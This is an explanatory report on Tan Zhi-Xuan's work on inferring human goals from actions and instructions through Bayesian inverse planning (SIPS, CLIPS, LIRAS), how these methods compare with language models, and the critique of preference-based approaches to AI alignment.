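# Tan Zhi-Xuan on inferring human goals and moving AI alignment beyond preferences

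## What problem is Tan Zhi-Xuan trying to solve?

Tan Zhi-Xuan is a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore who studies how AI systems can help people without knowing for certain what those people want. Tan develops algorithms that infer a person's goal from their actions and words, even when the actions are mistaken or the instructions are vague. Tan also works on the philosophical question of what standard an AI system should meet when it acts for someone, given that a person's preferences may not reflect their values well.

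A simple example shows both problems. A player walks through a maze that holds a red gem and a blue gem, each behind a locked door, while a software assistant watches and can fetch keys. The player heads towards the red gem, stops, and turns back. The player may be going back for a forgotten key, or may now prefer the blue gem. If the assistant fetches a key straight away, it may waste the key on the wrong door, but if it waits until the player's goal is obvious, there is little left to help with. *MindZero* (2026), a paper on training AI models to infer mental states, describes the same problem in a task where a helper watches someone assemble two coloured blocks. The helper can do less if it infers the goal late, but if it guesses wrong early, it works towards the wrong goal and then has to change course.

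People do this without much trouble. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) cite evidence that 18-month-old infants will offer help to an adult whose plan they have just watched fail. The paper's test cases include mazes of keys, doors and gems much like the one above.

### Preferences, utilities and rewards

Most formal work on this problem borrows its vocabulary from economics and decision theory, where a preference is a ranking of one option over another. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe that the word can mean at least three things: a disposition to choose an option, a liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour.

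A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Not every set of preferences can be represented this way. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that preferences can be if they obey certain axioms, among them that the person can rank any two options (ties allowed) and that the rankings never run in a circle.

A reward function is more fine-grained. It gives a number to each state and action, and the sum of those numbers over time scores a whole course of behaviour:

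$$U(\xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\xi$ is the sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$. In the maze, a reward of −1 for every step until the player reaches the gem would give shorter routes higher scores. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent acting under uncertainty considers each available action, multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total.

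Three well-known methods in AI build on these notions. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person's behaviour, assumes the person is roughly maximising a sum of rewards, and searches for a reward function that would explain what the person did. In an assistance game, the observer also takes part. As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) define it in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the human knows the goal and the robot must infer it, by watching and interacting, in order to help. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to train chatbots, starts from stated preferences. People compare pairs of outputs, developers fit a reward function to those comparisons, and the system learns to produce outputs that score highly.

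All of these methods need some account of how preferences show up in choices, because people do not reliably pick the option they like best. The usual account is Boltzmann rationality, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical physics:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

The probability of a choice $c$ grows exponentially with its expected utility, at a rate set by the parameter $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ rises, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1. If there are only two options and their expected utilities differ by $\Delta$, the person picks the better one with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\beta\Delta})$. Developers who use RLHF typically apply this two-option form to people's comparisons of answers, treating each comparison as noisy evidence about an underlying reward.

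### Working back from actions to goals

The first strand of Zhi-Xuan's research grew out of cognitive science, particularly *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009). The paper begins with a woman walking down a street who pauses, turns, and runs the other way. An onlooker might think that she is moving erratically towards wherever she was going, that she changed her mind, or that she has just finished one errand and is off to the next. Baker and colleagues set out to explain how people reach such interpretations from so little evidence.

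Their answer is inverse planning. Planning runs from a goal to actions: someone who wants the red gem works out a route to it. Inverse planning runs the other way, from the observed actions to the goals and plans that would explain them. The step back uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{environment}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

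The last factor is the prior, which is how likely each goal was before the person moved. The factor before it is the likelihood, which comes from a model of planning. For each possible goal, the observer works out how probable these actions would be if the person pursued that goal fairly efficiently. Baker and colleagues modeled this rough efficiency with the Boltzmann rule and a small penalty for every step. The wider approach is called Bayesian theory of mind, and it infers beliefs in the same way as goals. The 2009 models infer only goals and assume that the person can see the whole environment.

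The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Let the player stand at a fork. Going left leaves 3 steps to the red gem and going right leaves 5; for the blue gem the numbers are reversed. Take utility to be minus the number of steps remaining, set $\beta = 1$, and begin with even odds on the two gems. A player who wants red goes left with probability

$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3} + e^{-5}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

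and a player who wants blue goes left with probability 0.12. The player goes left. With even priors, the probability that red is the goal is therefore 0.88. If the next step presents the same gap of two between pressing on and turning back, and the player presses on, the odds in favour of red multiply by $e^2$ again, from about 7 to 1 to about 55 to 1, which is a probability of 0.98.

The observer's confidence in this model depends on $\beta$, which somebody has to choose or estimate. After the first step left, the probability of red would have been only 0.73 with $\beta = 0.5$ and more than 0.99 with $\beta = 3$. If the player takes a wrong turn, going two steps left and then two steps back, each return step cancels the evidence from an earlier one, and the probability of red returns to 0.5. The model can't represent a change of mind or a trip to fetch a key, so it treats the whole detour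 as noise.

Baker and colleagues compared several ways of making that room. One model assumed a single fixed goal, as in the calculation above. Another let the goal change along the way with a small probability, and a third allowed a stop at a subgoal. To check whether these models were necessary, they also tested a simple rule of thumb that the goal is probably whatever the agent has just moved towards. Sixteen participants watched dots travel through a grid with a wall and three marked goals. Whenever the animation paused, they rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, another sixteen saw longer stretches of the path and judged which goal the dot had "in mind" at an earlier point. The figures below are correlations between each model's predictions and the participants' average ratings.

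| Model | Judging as the path unfolds | Judging an earlier point afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| One goal, possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The model with changing goals did best in both experiments, but the rule of thumb came close, and in the first experiment the difference comes from a few trials. In those trials, the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to goal B, but the dot went around the wall. Its latest movement then fitted A and B equally well, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely, evidently because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. An observer can draw that inference by comparing the whole path with the routes not taken, but not by looking only at the last step.

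These results concern agreement with human onlookers in a tiny world where every possible goal is labeled. They leave open whether the method would be fast or accurate enough for a machine that has to help somebody. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identified two obstacles in their 2020 paper. An observer who must solve the planning problem for every possible goal in advance soon runs out of computing power. Random slips in single actions are also a poor model of human error, since people often go wrong because planning is hard and they stop thinking too early. The goal-inference algorithms Zhi-Xuan has built since start from these two problems.

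### From MIT to Singapore

Joshua Tenenbaum, one of the 2009 paper's three authors, supervised Zhi-Xuan's doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology together with Vikash Mansinghka. Mansinghka's group develops probabilistic programming tools, which let a researcher write a model with uncertain parts as a computer program and then run Bayesian inference on it. MIT CSAIL's notice of the *Thesis Defense* also lists Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on the 2016 paper that introduced assistance games, as a committee member. Zhi-Xuan's thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2025), starts with inferring goals from actions, then infers them from ambiguous instructions as well, and then turns to learning a society's norms from its members' behavior.

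In August 2025 Zhi-Xuan became an assistant professor in Singapore, with a joint appointment at A*STAR, the country's public research agency. (Tan is the family name, but this report uses the form Zhi-Xuan publishes under.) They run the CoSI Lab there, which works on what they call "rational, model-based AI engineering". A seminar page from the CoSI Lab (2025) describes this as treating both humans and AI systems as approximately rational agents who hold coherent, probabilistic models of the social world. The assistant in the maze, for example, would contain explicit models of the doors and keys and of how the player plans. It would also assign each goal a probability that a programmer could read and check.

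Zhi-Xuan's grant proposal, *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*, lays out the programme at three scales, starting with agents that assist one user, for instance on the web or in a video game, then agents that work within teams and institutions and follow their norms, and finally tools that help people deliberate and negotiate. The proposal contrasts this approach with assistants that rely on large language models throughout, which it describes as unreliable at long plans and at reasoning about other minds. That criticism becomes more dated with each new generation of models, but the argument for being able to inspect the system's uncertainty does not depend on language models staying weak. Zhi-Xuan's own systems use language models to interpret what people say and leave the planning to other components.

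Zhi-Xuan's philosophical work has become part of the engineering agenda. At a seminar hosted by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, in January 2026, Zhi-Xuan discussed automated negotiation and market intermediaries for a world with many AI agents. According to the foundation's announcement, *Updates in Cooperative AI* (2026), Zhi-Xuan planned to argue that such institutions could eliminate much of what people care about unless their designers start from "thicker accounts of human values and rationality". Zhi-Xuan returned to the subject of many AI systems serving many ends at the foundation's summer school in August 2026.

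### The preferentist approach

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues published in *Philosophical Studies* in November 2024, gives the fullest description of the approach that a thicker account would replace. AI alignment is the project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the dominant practice in the field puts preferences in the place of values, which they call the preferentist approach. They attribute four theses to this approach. In the last two, a "principal" is a person on whose behalf an AI system acts.

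1. Human behaviour is well modelled as the approximate maximisation of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and researchers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system aligned with a single principal acts so as to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
4. An AI system aligned with several principals acts so as to satisfy their combined preferences as fully as possible.

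Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not suggest that every researcher holds all four views, but they think most approaches assume at least two. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, offers some outside support for this diagnosis. It found that most of the papers never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. However, the reviewers started from the preferentist critique, so their reading of the field is not wholly independent.

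Under the preferentist's third thesis, the assistant in the maze only needs to estimate what the player prefers and act to satisfy that preference. Suppose that fetching the red gem's key saves the player 2 steps if red is the goal and adds 20 if it is not. After the player takes one step to the left, the expected gain from fetching the key is 0.88 × 2 − 0.12 × 20, or about −0.6 steps, so the assistant waits. After the second step, the expected gain is 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 20, or about 1.6 steps, so the assistant goes to fetch the key.

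Zhi-Xuan and colleagues keep the first half of that procedure, in which an assistant must learn what its user wants. They propose using models of human planning, of the kind the first strand develops, as the assistant's theory of mind. They treat learning how to help, given those wants, as a separate task, to be judged by what people would expect of a good assistant. People might expect it to ask before it spends a key, or to stand back while the player enjoys the puzzle. A defender of the third thesis can account for both examples by counting the wish to be asked, or to be left alone, among the player's preferences. That is harder if the red gem belongs to somebody else. The assistant can then be 98 per cent sure of what the player wants and still have good reason not to fetch the key.

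## How can a machine infer a goal from mistakes and vague instructions?

The 2020 paper addresses both obstacles with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which assumes that the player hasn't worked out the whole route in advance either. People plan a little, act, and plan again when the plan runs out. An observer who assumes this saves computation by imagining only short stretches of planning for each goal, and also expects the mistakes people make when they stop thinking too early.

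### A player who plans a few steps at a time

SIPS simulates such a player. In the program that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote, the simulated player has a goal, say the blue gem, and goes through four steps:

1. It draws a random search budget, the number of situations it will examine before it stops thinking. At the paper's usual settings the average is 38.
2. It looks for a route with a noisy version of A*, a standard search algorithm. Ordinary A* always examines next the state $s$ with the lowest $f(s) = c(s) + h(s)$, the cost of getting there plus an estimate of the cost still to come. The simulated player picks a state with probability proportional to $e^{-f(s)/\gamma}$, so it sometimes examines a worse one.
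3. When the budget runs out, it follows the partial plan that leads to the last state it picked.
4. At the end of that plan, or in a situation the plan didn't cover, it draws a new budget and searches again from where it stands.

The usual noise setting is $\gamma = 0.1$, which makes the player about 22,000 times as likely to pick a state that looks one step better. Most of its mistakes must therefore come from the small search budget and the estimate $h$. In the maze, $h$ is the grid distance, which ignores walls and doors. A short search guided by $h$ can easily end at a door near the gem, even if the player lacks the keys it needs beyond that door.

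The observer can't see the budget or the plan, so it keeps a set of weighted hypotheses, each combining a guess about the goal with a guess about the plan so far. When the player moves, the observer runs the simulated search for one more stretch, but only for hypotheses whose plans have run out. It then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by how well the predicted situation fits the one it sees, allowing for some noise. The probability that the blue gem is the goal is the share of the total weight on hypotheses with that goal.

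Eventually a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight. SIPS then resamples, dropping low-weight hypotheses and copying high-weight ones. It can also revise the remaining hypotheses by swapping in a goal close to the player's current position, or by going back to roughly where the imagined path diverged from the real one and replanning from there. A statistical acceptance rule keeps these revisions consistent with Bayes' rule. The revisions bring back goals that the observer discarded too soon.

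In one of the paper's mazes, a player who wants the blue gem picks up one key, carries on, and then turns back for a second. After the first key, SIPS rates the yellow gem as the most likely goal. It switches to blue once the player goes back for the second key, because a short-sighted player heading for blue would make that trip. A model based on Boltzmann rationality interprets the return as a series of random slips, as in the fork calculation, and still rates yellow as most likely.

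Another player wastes a key on the first door on the way to the blue gem, when they should have collected two other keys from the bottom of the maze. SIPS rules out the red gem when the player walks past its door, and infers that they want the blue gem when they unlock the wrong door. Earlier methods of plan recognition couldn't make this inference because they assumed that the goal was always still achievable, even though a player who has just locked themselves out is the one who most needs help.

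### Accuracy and speed

To see whether people read such behaviour the same way, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed eight people ten trajectories, six of them with detours or failures, and asked them to guess the goal every six steps. They compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a Boltzmann-rational policy for each goal in advance. The maze has around 100,000 states, too many for the ordinary version to finish, so the researchers gave a second version the trajectories beforehand to focus its computation on states the player would visit. This version's correlation with the average human judgement was 0.51, compared with 0.89 for SIPS. This was a pilot study, and the researchers designed its trajectories to display the kinds of mistake that SIPS models.

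The larger test covered four domains. Taxi has only 125 states. In Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and in Intrusion Detection, an attacker pursues one of 20 combinations of attacks on up to ten servers. The table gives the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first, measured a quarter and three quarters of the way through each one.

| Domain | SIPS | Inverse RL | Inverse RL with advance knowledge | Seconds per step, in the same order |
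|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 0.53, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.92 | 0.42, 0.86 | 2.55, 0.16, 0.12 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44, 0.80 | 0.86, 154, 7.01 |
| Block Words | 0.78, 0.91 | 0.42, 0.56 | 0.73, 0.96 | 4.15, 63.6, 2.12 |
| Intrusion Detection | 0.65, 0.87 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.94, 1.00 | 28.0, 1069, 6.00 |

SIPS easily beats ordinary inverse reinforcement learning except late in Taxi, where the world is small enough to solve completely. The version with advance knowledge does better than SIPS late in every domain, but no real assistant could use it, because the assistant would have to know where the player was about to go. The early column matters more for an assistant, and SIPS leads even the advance-knowledge version there in three of the four domains.

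In the grant proposal, Zhi-Xuan describes SIPS as a "100-1000x speed-up" over earlier methods, which is fairly accurate for the maze but overstates the gain elsewhere. In the maze, SIPS was about 179 times faster per step, and start-up time fell roughly a thousandfold, from 3,326 seconds to 3.3. Per step, SIPS was about 38 times faster in Intrusion Detection and 15 times faster in Block Words, but 16 times slower in Taxi.

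The test also favoured SIPS, because the imperfect trajectories came from the same simulated player, with the same settings, that SIPS uses to interpret behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues checked how much this mattered. Late in the maze, accuracy was 0.73 with matched settings, 0.53 when the simulated player gave up searching much sooner than SIPS assumed, and 0.58 for agents with Boltzmann-style errors. On trajectories from five people, accuracy was 0.79 in the maze and 0.73 in Block Words, compared with 0.87 in Block Words with matched settings. That is a good result for a model nobody had fitted to those people, though the sample is very small.

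### Adding words

People who want help usually ask for it, often vaguely. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to instructions with a system called CLIPS. It models the human as having a joint plan for what they and the assistant will each do. In this model, the human carries out their own part and occasionally mentions a few important steps of the plan.

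For every possible goal, CLIPS computes a joint plan and picks out the steps worth mentioning. A language model then estimates how likely a person who meant those steps would be to use the words the assistant heard. That is all the language model does; it never picks a goal or an action. The rest is Bayes' rule with one extra factor:

$$P(g \mid \text{actions}, \text{words}) \propto P(g) \times P(\text{actions} \mid \text{plan for } g) \times P(\text{words} \mid \text{plan for } g)$$

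CLIPS keeps the idea of planning on the fly but drops the random search budget. It again models the choice of actions as Boltzmann-rational, with uncertainty about $\beta$.

The assistant counts only the human's actions as evidence. If it also counted its own, it could infer from its past inactivity that the joint plan gave it nothing to do, and so remain inactive.

In one of the paper's problems, the human player asks, "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. The invented numbers below show how CLIPS can choose a key when there are three candidate gems with equal priors.

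| Candidate goal | Fit of the words | Fit of the player's steps | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem, whose plan uses Key 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| A gem whose plan uses another red key | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| A gem whose plan uses no red key | 0.001 | 0.5 | less than 0.01 |

The request fits the first two goals equally well, and the player's steps fit the first and third equally well, so only the first is likely given both. CLIPS does fetch Key 2. In general, it takes the action with the lowest expected remaining cost, weighting each goal by its probability. This makes it cautious in another problem, where the player asks for a red door and there are two. CLIPS unlocks the one that leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, so it doesn't have to decide between them.

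The tests used 30 maze problems and 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated household. A hundred people also judged 15 maze problems each. These are the maze results, and the language models in them date from 2024 or earlier.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision of the help chosen | Plan length relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
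| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| Literal instruction following | no goal inferred | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | not measured |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 | not measured |

The literal follower here is the better of two versions, the one that carries out the request most efficiently. Inferring the goal from actions alone does little better than guessing among the four gems, which would score 0.25. In VirtualHome, the gap between CLIPS and the literal follower was similar, and the literal follower's plans were 1.48 times as long.

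The GPT-4V result is weak evidence about language models in general, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the model only the last frame of the animation that the human participants watched and tested it once on each problem. The plan lengths also favor CLIPS somewhat, since the simulated human follows the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes.

CLIPS can't ask which key the player meant. To simplify planning, it assumes its uncertainty about the goal will disappear after the next action, so it never rates a question as worthwhile. The researchers propose to fix this by having the assistant plan for how its beliefs might change, which is much harder to compute.

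### More goals and machine-written worlds

SIPS and CLIPS both choose from a short list of goals that somebody wrote down, with at most 20 goals for SIPS and 12 for CLIPS. CLIPS checks every goal on its list. That stops working when the list grows into the thousands, and people's goals don't come as a list.

In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid relying on a list of possible goals. In their version of Block Words, the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left 145 to 807 candidates. The model uses letter statistics to complete partial words, much as a phone keyboard does, then uses inverse planning to rule out completions that don't fit the person's actions. If someone has built "ink", "pink" is a natural guess. If they then put a "t" on top of the "p", "pink" no longer makes sense,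 because they would have to take the "t" off again to use the "p".

A hundred people typed their guesses as the towers went up. On a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, the combined model scored 0.33 to 0.36 against the human guesses. Exact inference over every candidate word scored 0.31, word completion alone scored 0.30 to 0.32, and one half of the participants scored 0.44 against the other half. The margins are small, and the researchers tuned the models on the same guesses they scored them against. The saving in computation is more persuasive, since the model resembled people most when it kept only two hypotheses at a time. This answers the objection for settings where something can suggest plausible goals with little computation. Letter statistics do that for words, but an assistant in a kitchen or a web browser would need another source of suggestions.

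A second objection is that somebody has to write the world model. All these systems take a model written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that lists what each action requires and what it changes. *CEMIR vs. FISER*, a 2026 comparison of methods for recognising what a speaker intends, describes the field as increasingly relying on language models instead of hand-specified goal spaces.

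Zhi-Xuan's own group has gone some way in that direction. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025), on which Zhi-Xuan is a senior author, Ying, Truong and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write the PDDL model itself from the instructions and pictures. A successor to SIPS then did the inference. This system, LIRAS, agreed with human judgements more closely than OpenAI's o3 did on six of nine measures. Its leads were largest in stories about a student choosing a food truck and an astronaut crossing alien terrain. On the mazes the two were mostly close, and o3 was slightly ahead when a key opened a door of a different colour. But when one key could open several doors, o3's correlation fell to 0.52, compared with 0.75 for LIRAS.

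The most useful result in that paper comes from removing the Bayesian part. When Gemini still wrote the symbolic model but had to draw the conclusions itself, the correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.57 in the simple maze and from 0.74 to −0.11 with keys of a different colour. So a good description of the world wasn't enough, at least for that small model.

LIRAS still needs someone to list the possible actions, and it reads a picture one grid cell at a time, so the complaint that these are toy worlds still applies. Other groups have widened the range of settings a little. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) tested an explicit model against 60 people's judgements of which block structure someone was about to build, and the model did better than the planning and heuristic alternatives. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) notes that standard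 tests leave out social context even for actions that usually happen around other people, and adds relationships to the model. In a grant proposal, Zhi-Xuan promises a browser assistant, which will first need a new language for describing web pages to a planner. Until something like that assistant exists, nobody will know how well the approach works for ordinary users on ordinary websites.

### Are language models still bad at this?

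The grant proposal's claim that language models plan unreliably is out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set 360 new planning problems and checked every plan with a program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner and 205 for GPT-5. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231. GPT-3.5 had solved none, even with the names intact.

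Reliability varies between models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 per cent on an easier set of planning tasks without help, while GPT-5.4 did much worse until it used a PDDL pipeline.

Conventional planners still need less computing power than language models. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the planners usually solve a problem within seconds on one processor core, while the language models need large clusters of graphics chips. This matters a good deal for inverse planning, which runs its planner repeatedly for every goal under consideration. Explicit models can also be inspected. Zhi-Xuan made the case for the programme again in February 2026, in *Engineering Rational Cooperative AI via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, a talk for a seminar series on AI with quantitative safety guarantees. But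 any such guarantee holds only if the world model is right, which is less certain when a language model wrote it.

The evidence is more mixed for inferring what people are thinking. The proposal cites *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* by Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), which Zhi-Xuan co-authored. Their method, thought-tracing, borrows the structure of SIPS but uses a language model for every step. The model writes four hypotheses in plain English about what a character is thinking, rates how likely each makes the character's next action, and resamples the hypotheses. On one set of false-belief stories, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.5 to 76 per cent, above the 73 per cent of OpenAI's o1 at its highest effort. On questions about a person searching a house, o1 still did better, scoring 76.5 per cent compared with 69 for the best GPT-4o set-up. On the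 goal questions in that set, thought-tracing alone slightly lowered GPT-4o's score, from 39.8 to 37.8 per cent.

Kim and colleagues found that when a character keeps seeing an object but leaves it where it is, the models tend to infer, wrongly, that the character wants it. An explicit planner infers the opposite, because a character who wanted the object would have picked it up.

A simpler hybrid has since done much better on the same household questions. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate each story into PDDL, ran the actions through a program that tracked where everything was, and gave the result back to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 69.4 to 90.9 per cent and GPT-4o from 61.4 to 88.3, while people scored 82.5. The system uses no Bayesian inference. Much of what had looked like poor mind-reading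 came from losing track of the state of the world, which supports explicit world models but weakens the case for inverting a planner on top of them. Even so, 27 of the 40 remaining failures the researchers examined were errors of reasoning. In one, the model concluded that a woman was looking for chips even though she had seen some and left them there.

Language models still have trouble with harder tasks. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) had models plan actions that would give someone a particular belief. When the belief was false, each additional goal cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success by about 59 per cent. GPT-5 also got worse as the number of goals increased. Robotics researchers have kept the Bayesian framework but replaced the planner with a language model. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026),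 the model predicts what the human would do under each candidate goal, and the robot compares these predictions with what the human did.

No 2026 study appears to have tested SIPS, CLIPS or LIRAS against a current frontier model. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) includes an explicit Bayesian observer, but uses it as an approximate upper limit on the performance of small neural networks trained on the task. The observer is given the rule that determines how the simulated agents move, and the best network performed almost as well without being given it.

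*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Its symbolic method counts how many of each goal's essential steps the observer has already seen, without using probabilities or modelling error. Averaged over four planning domains, with half the actions visible, this method included the true goal among its top choices in 69 per cent of problems, compared with 45 per cent for GPT-5.4. With every action visible, the figures were 99 and 79 per cent. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, reached 97 per cent, so not all language models share the weakness. Every plan in the test reaches its goal, so the test includes no case like the player who wastes a key.

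## Why might preferences be the wrong foundation?

When a player wastes a key on the wrong door, SIPS treats the action as a mistake, but only because every possible goal on its list is a gem. If "open that door" had been on the list, the same action would have counted as a success. An observer has to assume something about what people want before it can call any of their actions a mistake, yet it is supposed to learn what they want from those actions. This difficulty is part of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' case against the first two preferentist theses, which concern how people choose and how rational agents should choose.

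### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The random errors in Boltzmann rationality average out if the observer watches for long enough, but many human errors don't. People weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, answer differently when somebody rewords the question, and let irrelevant numbers shift their estimates.

Suppose someone never uses their gym membership and would be better off cancelling it, but lets it renew every month. If the difference in utility is the same as at the fork in the maze, a Boltzmann-rational person would renew 12 per cent of the time. The probability of ten renewals in a row would then be less than one in a billion, so the observer concludes that the person must want the membership, and becomes more certain with another year of data.

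Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that we can't fix this problem by estimating people's biases along with their preferences from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour, mistakes included. The observer sees only the behaviour $\pi$ and looks for a pair that satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. For any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. A player who walks to the red gem may want it and plan well, or may want to avoid it and plan as badly as possible. They may also want nothing and simply walk that way, or plan well and want only to take exactly the steps they took. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every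 situation.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes hardly any extra code, so wanting the gem and planning well is about as simple as hating the gem and planning backwards. They also argue that the empty explanations are simpler than the sensible one, which has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A faithful model of human planning would have to include that difference.

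Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show how the same action can fit opposite motives. Alice has a strong hand, Bob has been playing confidently, and Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and call because her cards are good, or she may want to flatter him by losing and call because his confidence makes her think he'll win. An observer who saw how she reached the decision could tell which, but only if they already knew which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation can't supply.

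Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose such an assumption, resource rationality, which holds that people make good use of limited time and computation. A habit saves the effort of planning, for example, and people can overestimate dramatic risks because they sensibly sample only a few memorable cases. The assumption rules out people who plan backwards, since working against your own goals is never a good use of limited thought. It also gives more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. The researchers say only that the assumption "may" avoid the problem.

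Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea and thought that it looked extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumed human goals were roughly the same as evolution's. Their second objection applies to theories that explain biases as adaptations to an ancestral environment, but the justification for SIPS's limited search budget doesn't depend on such an explanation.

The player who wanted only to take exactly those steps is harder to rule out, because they got everything they wanted with almost no thought and so are perfectly resource-rational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the same problem with a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges, and whose utility function might assign 1 to that sequence of purchases. They suggest giving less credence to utility functions that are very hard to compute, but this one is easy to compute, so something else has to exclude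 it. In SIPS, the list of gems does this.

So resource rationality does assume part of the answer. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, every method has to, and it matters whether the assumption is a good one. They point out that people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, and so must share some assumptions of this kind. SIPS agrees with human observers, which suggests that it makes similar assumptions. But it could agree with observers and still be wrong about the person they are watching, and observers might well disagree about the gym member.

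### Promises and values without a common scale

Even with the right model of planning, an observer needs a way to represent what people want. Suppose two players stand on the same square with the same keys, but one has promised to leave the red gem for a friend. A function that assigns a reward to each state and action gives both players the same reward for taking the gem, because their current states are identical. A programmer can add "has made a promise" to the description of the state, but would have to do the same for every past event that might matter.

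A utility function over whole histories can represent the promise, but it also allows oddities like the shopper's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to intermediate formats. Temporal logic can directly express the rule that one event must not follow another, and a reward machine assigns rewards using a small diagram that tracks what has happened so far.

Reward and utility functions also put every option on a single scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where you would be at severe risk of poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose the first option, A, gets invented scores of 9 for freedom and 4 for security, and the second, B, gets 4 and 8. Someone may be unable to say which is better, and this need not be a tie. If A and B were equal, a slightly worse version of A would be worse than B. But the same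 person may be just as unable to choose between B and A-minus, which scores 9 for freedom and 3 for security and is plainly worse than A. Assigning a single number to each option cannot reproduce this pattern, which philosophers call a preferential gap.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. According to Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, about half of the participants made choices that don't fit standard models of rational preference. Li attributes such inconsistency to uncertainty, though, which differs from having values with no common scale because someone who is only uncertain may work out the answer later.

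To model choices like the emigrant's, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a framework called Evaluate, Commensurate, then Decide, which has three stages:

1. The person evaluates each country separately for freedom, security and anything else they value. These judgements can be complicated. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, you have to work out the other person's goal and then whether the action advanced it.
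2. They commensurate the results, weighing them against each other in a way that depends on the circumstances. A parent who insists on at least 5 points for security ends up with B, and a dissident who puts freedom first ends up with A. If no way of weighing them seems right, the gap remains.
3. They decide what to do, using whatever ranking they have, complete or not.

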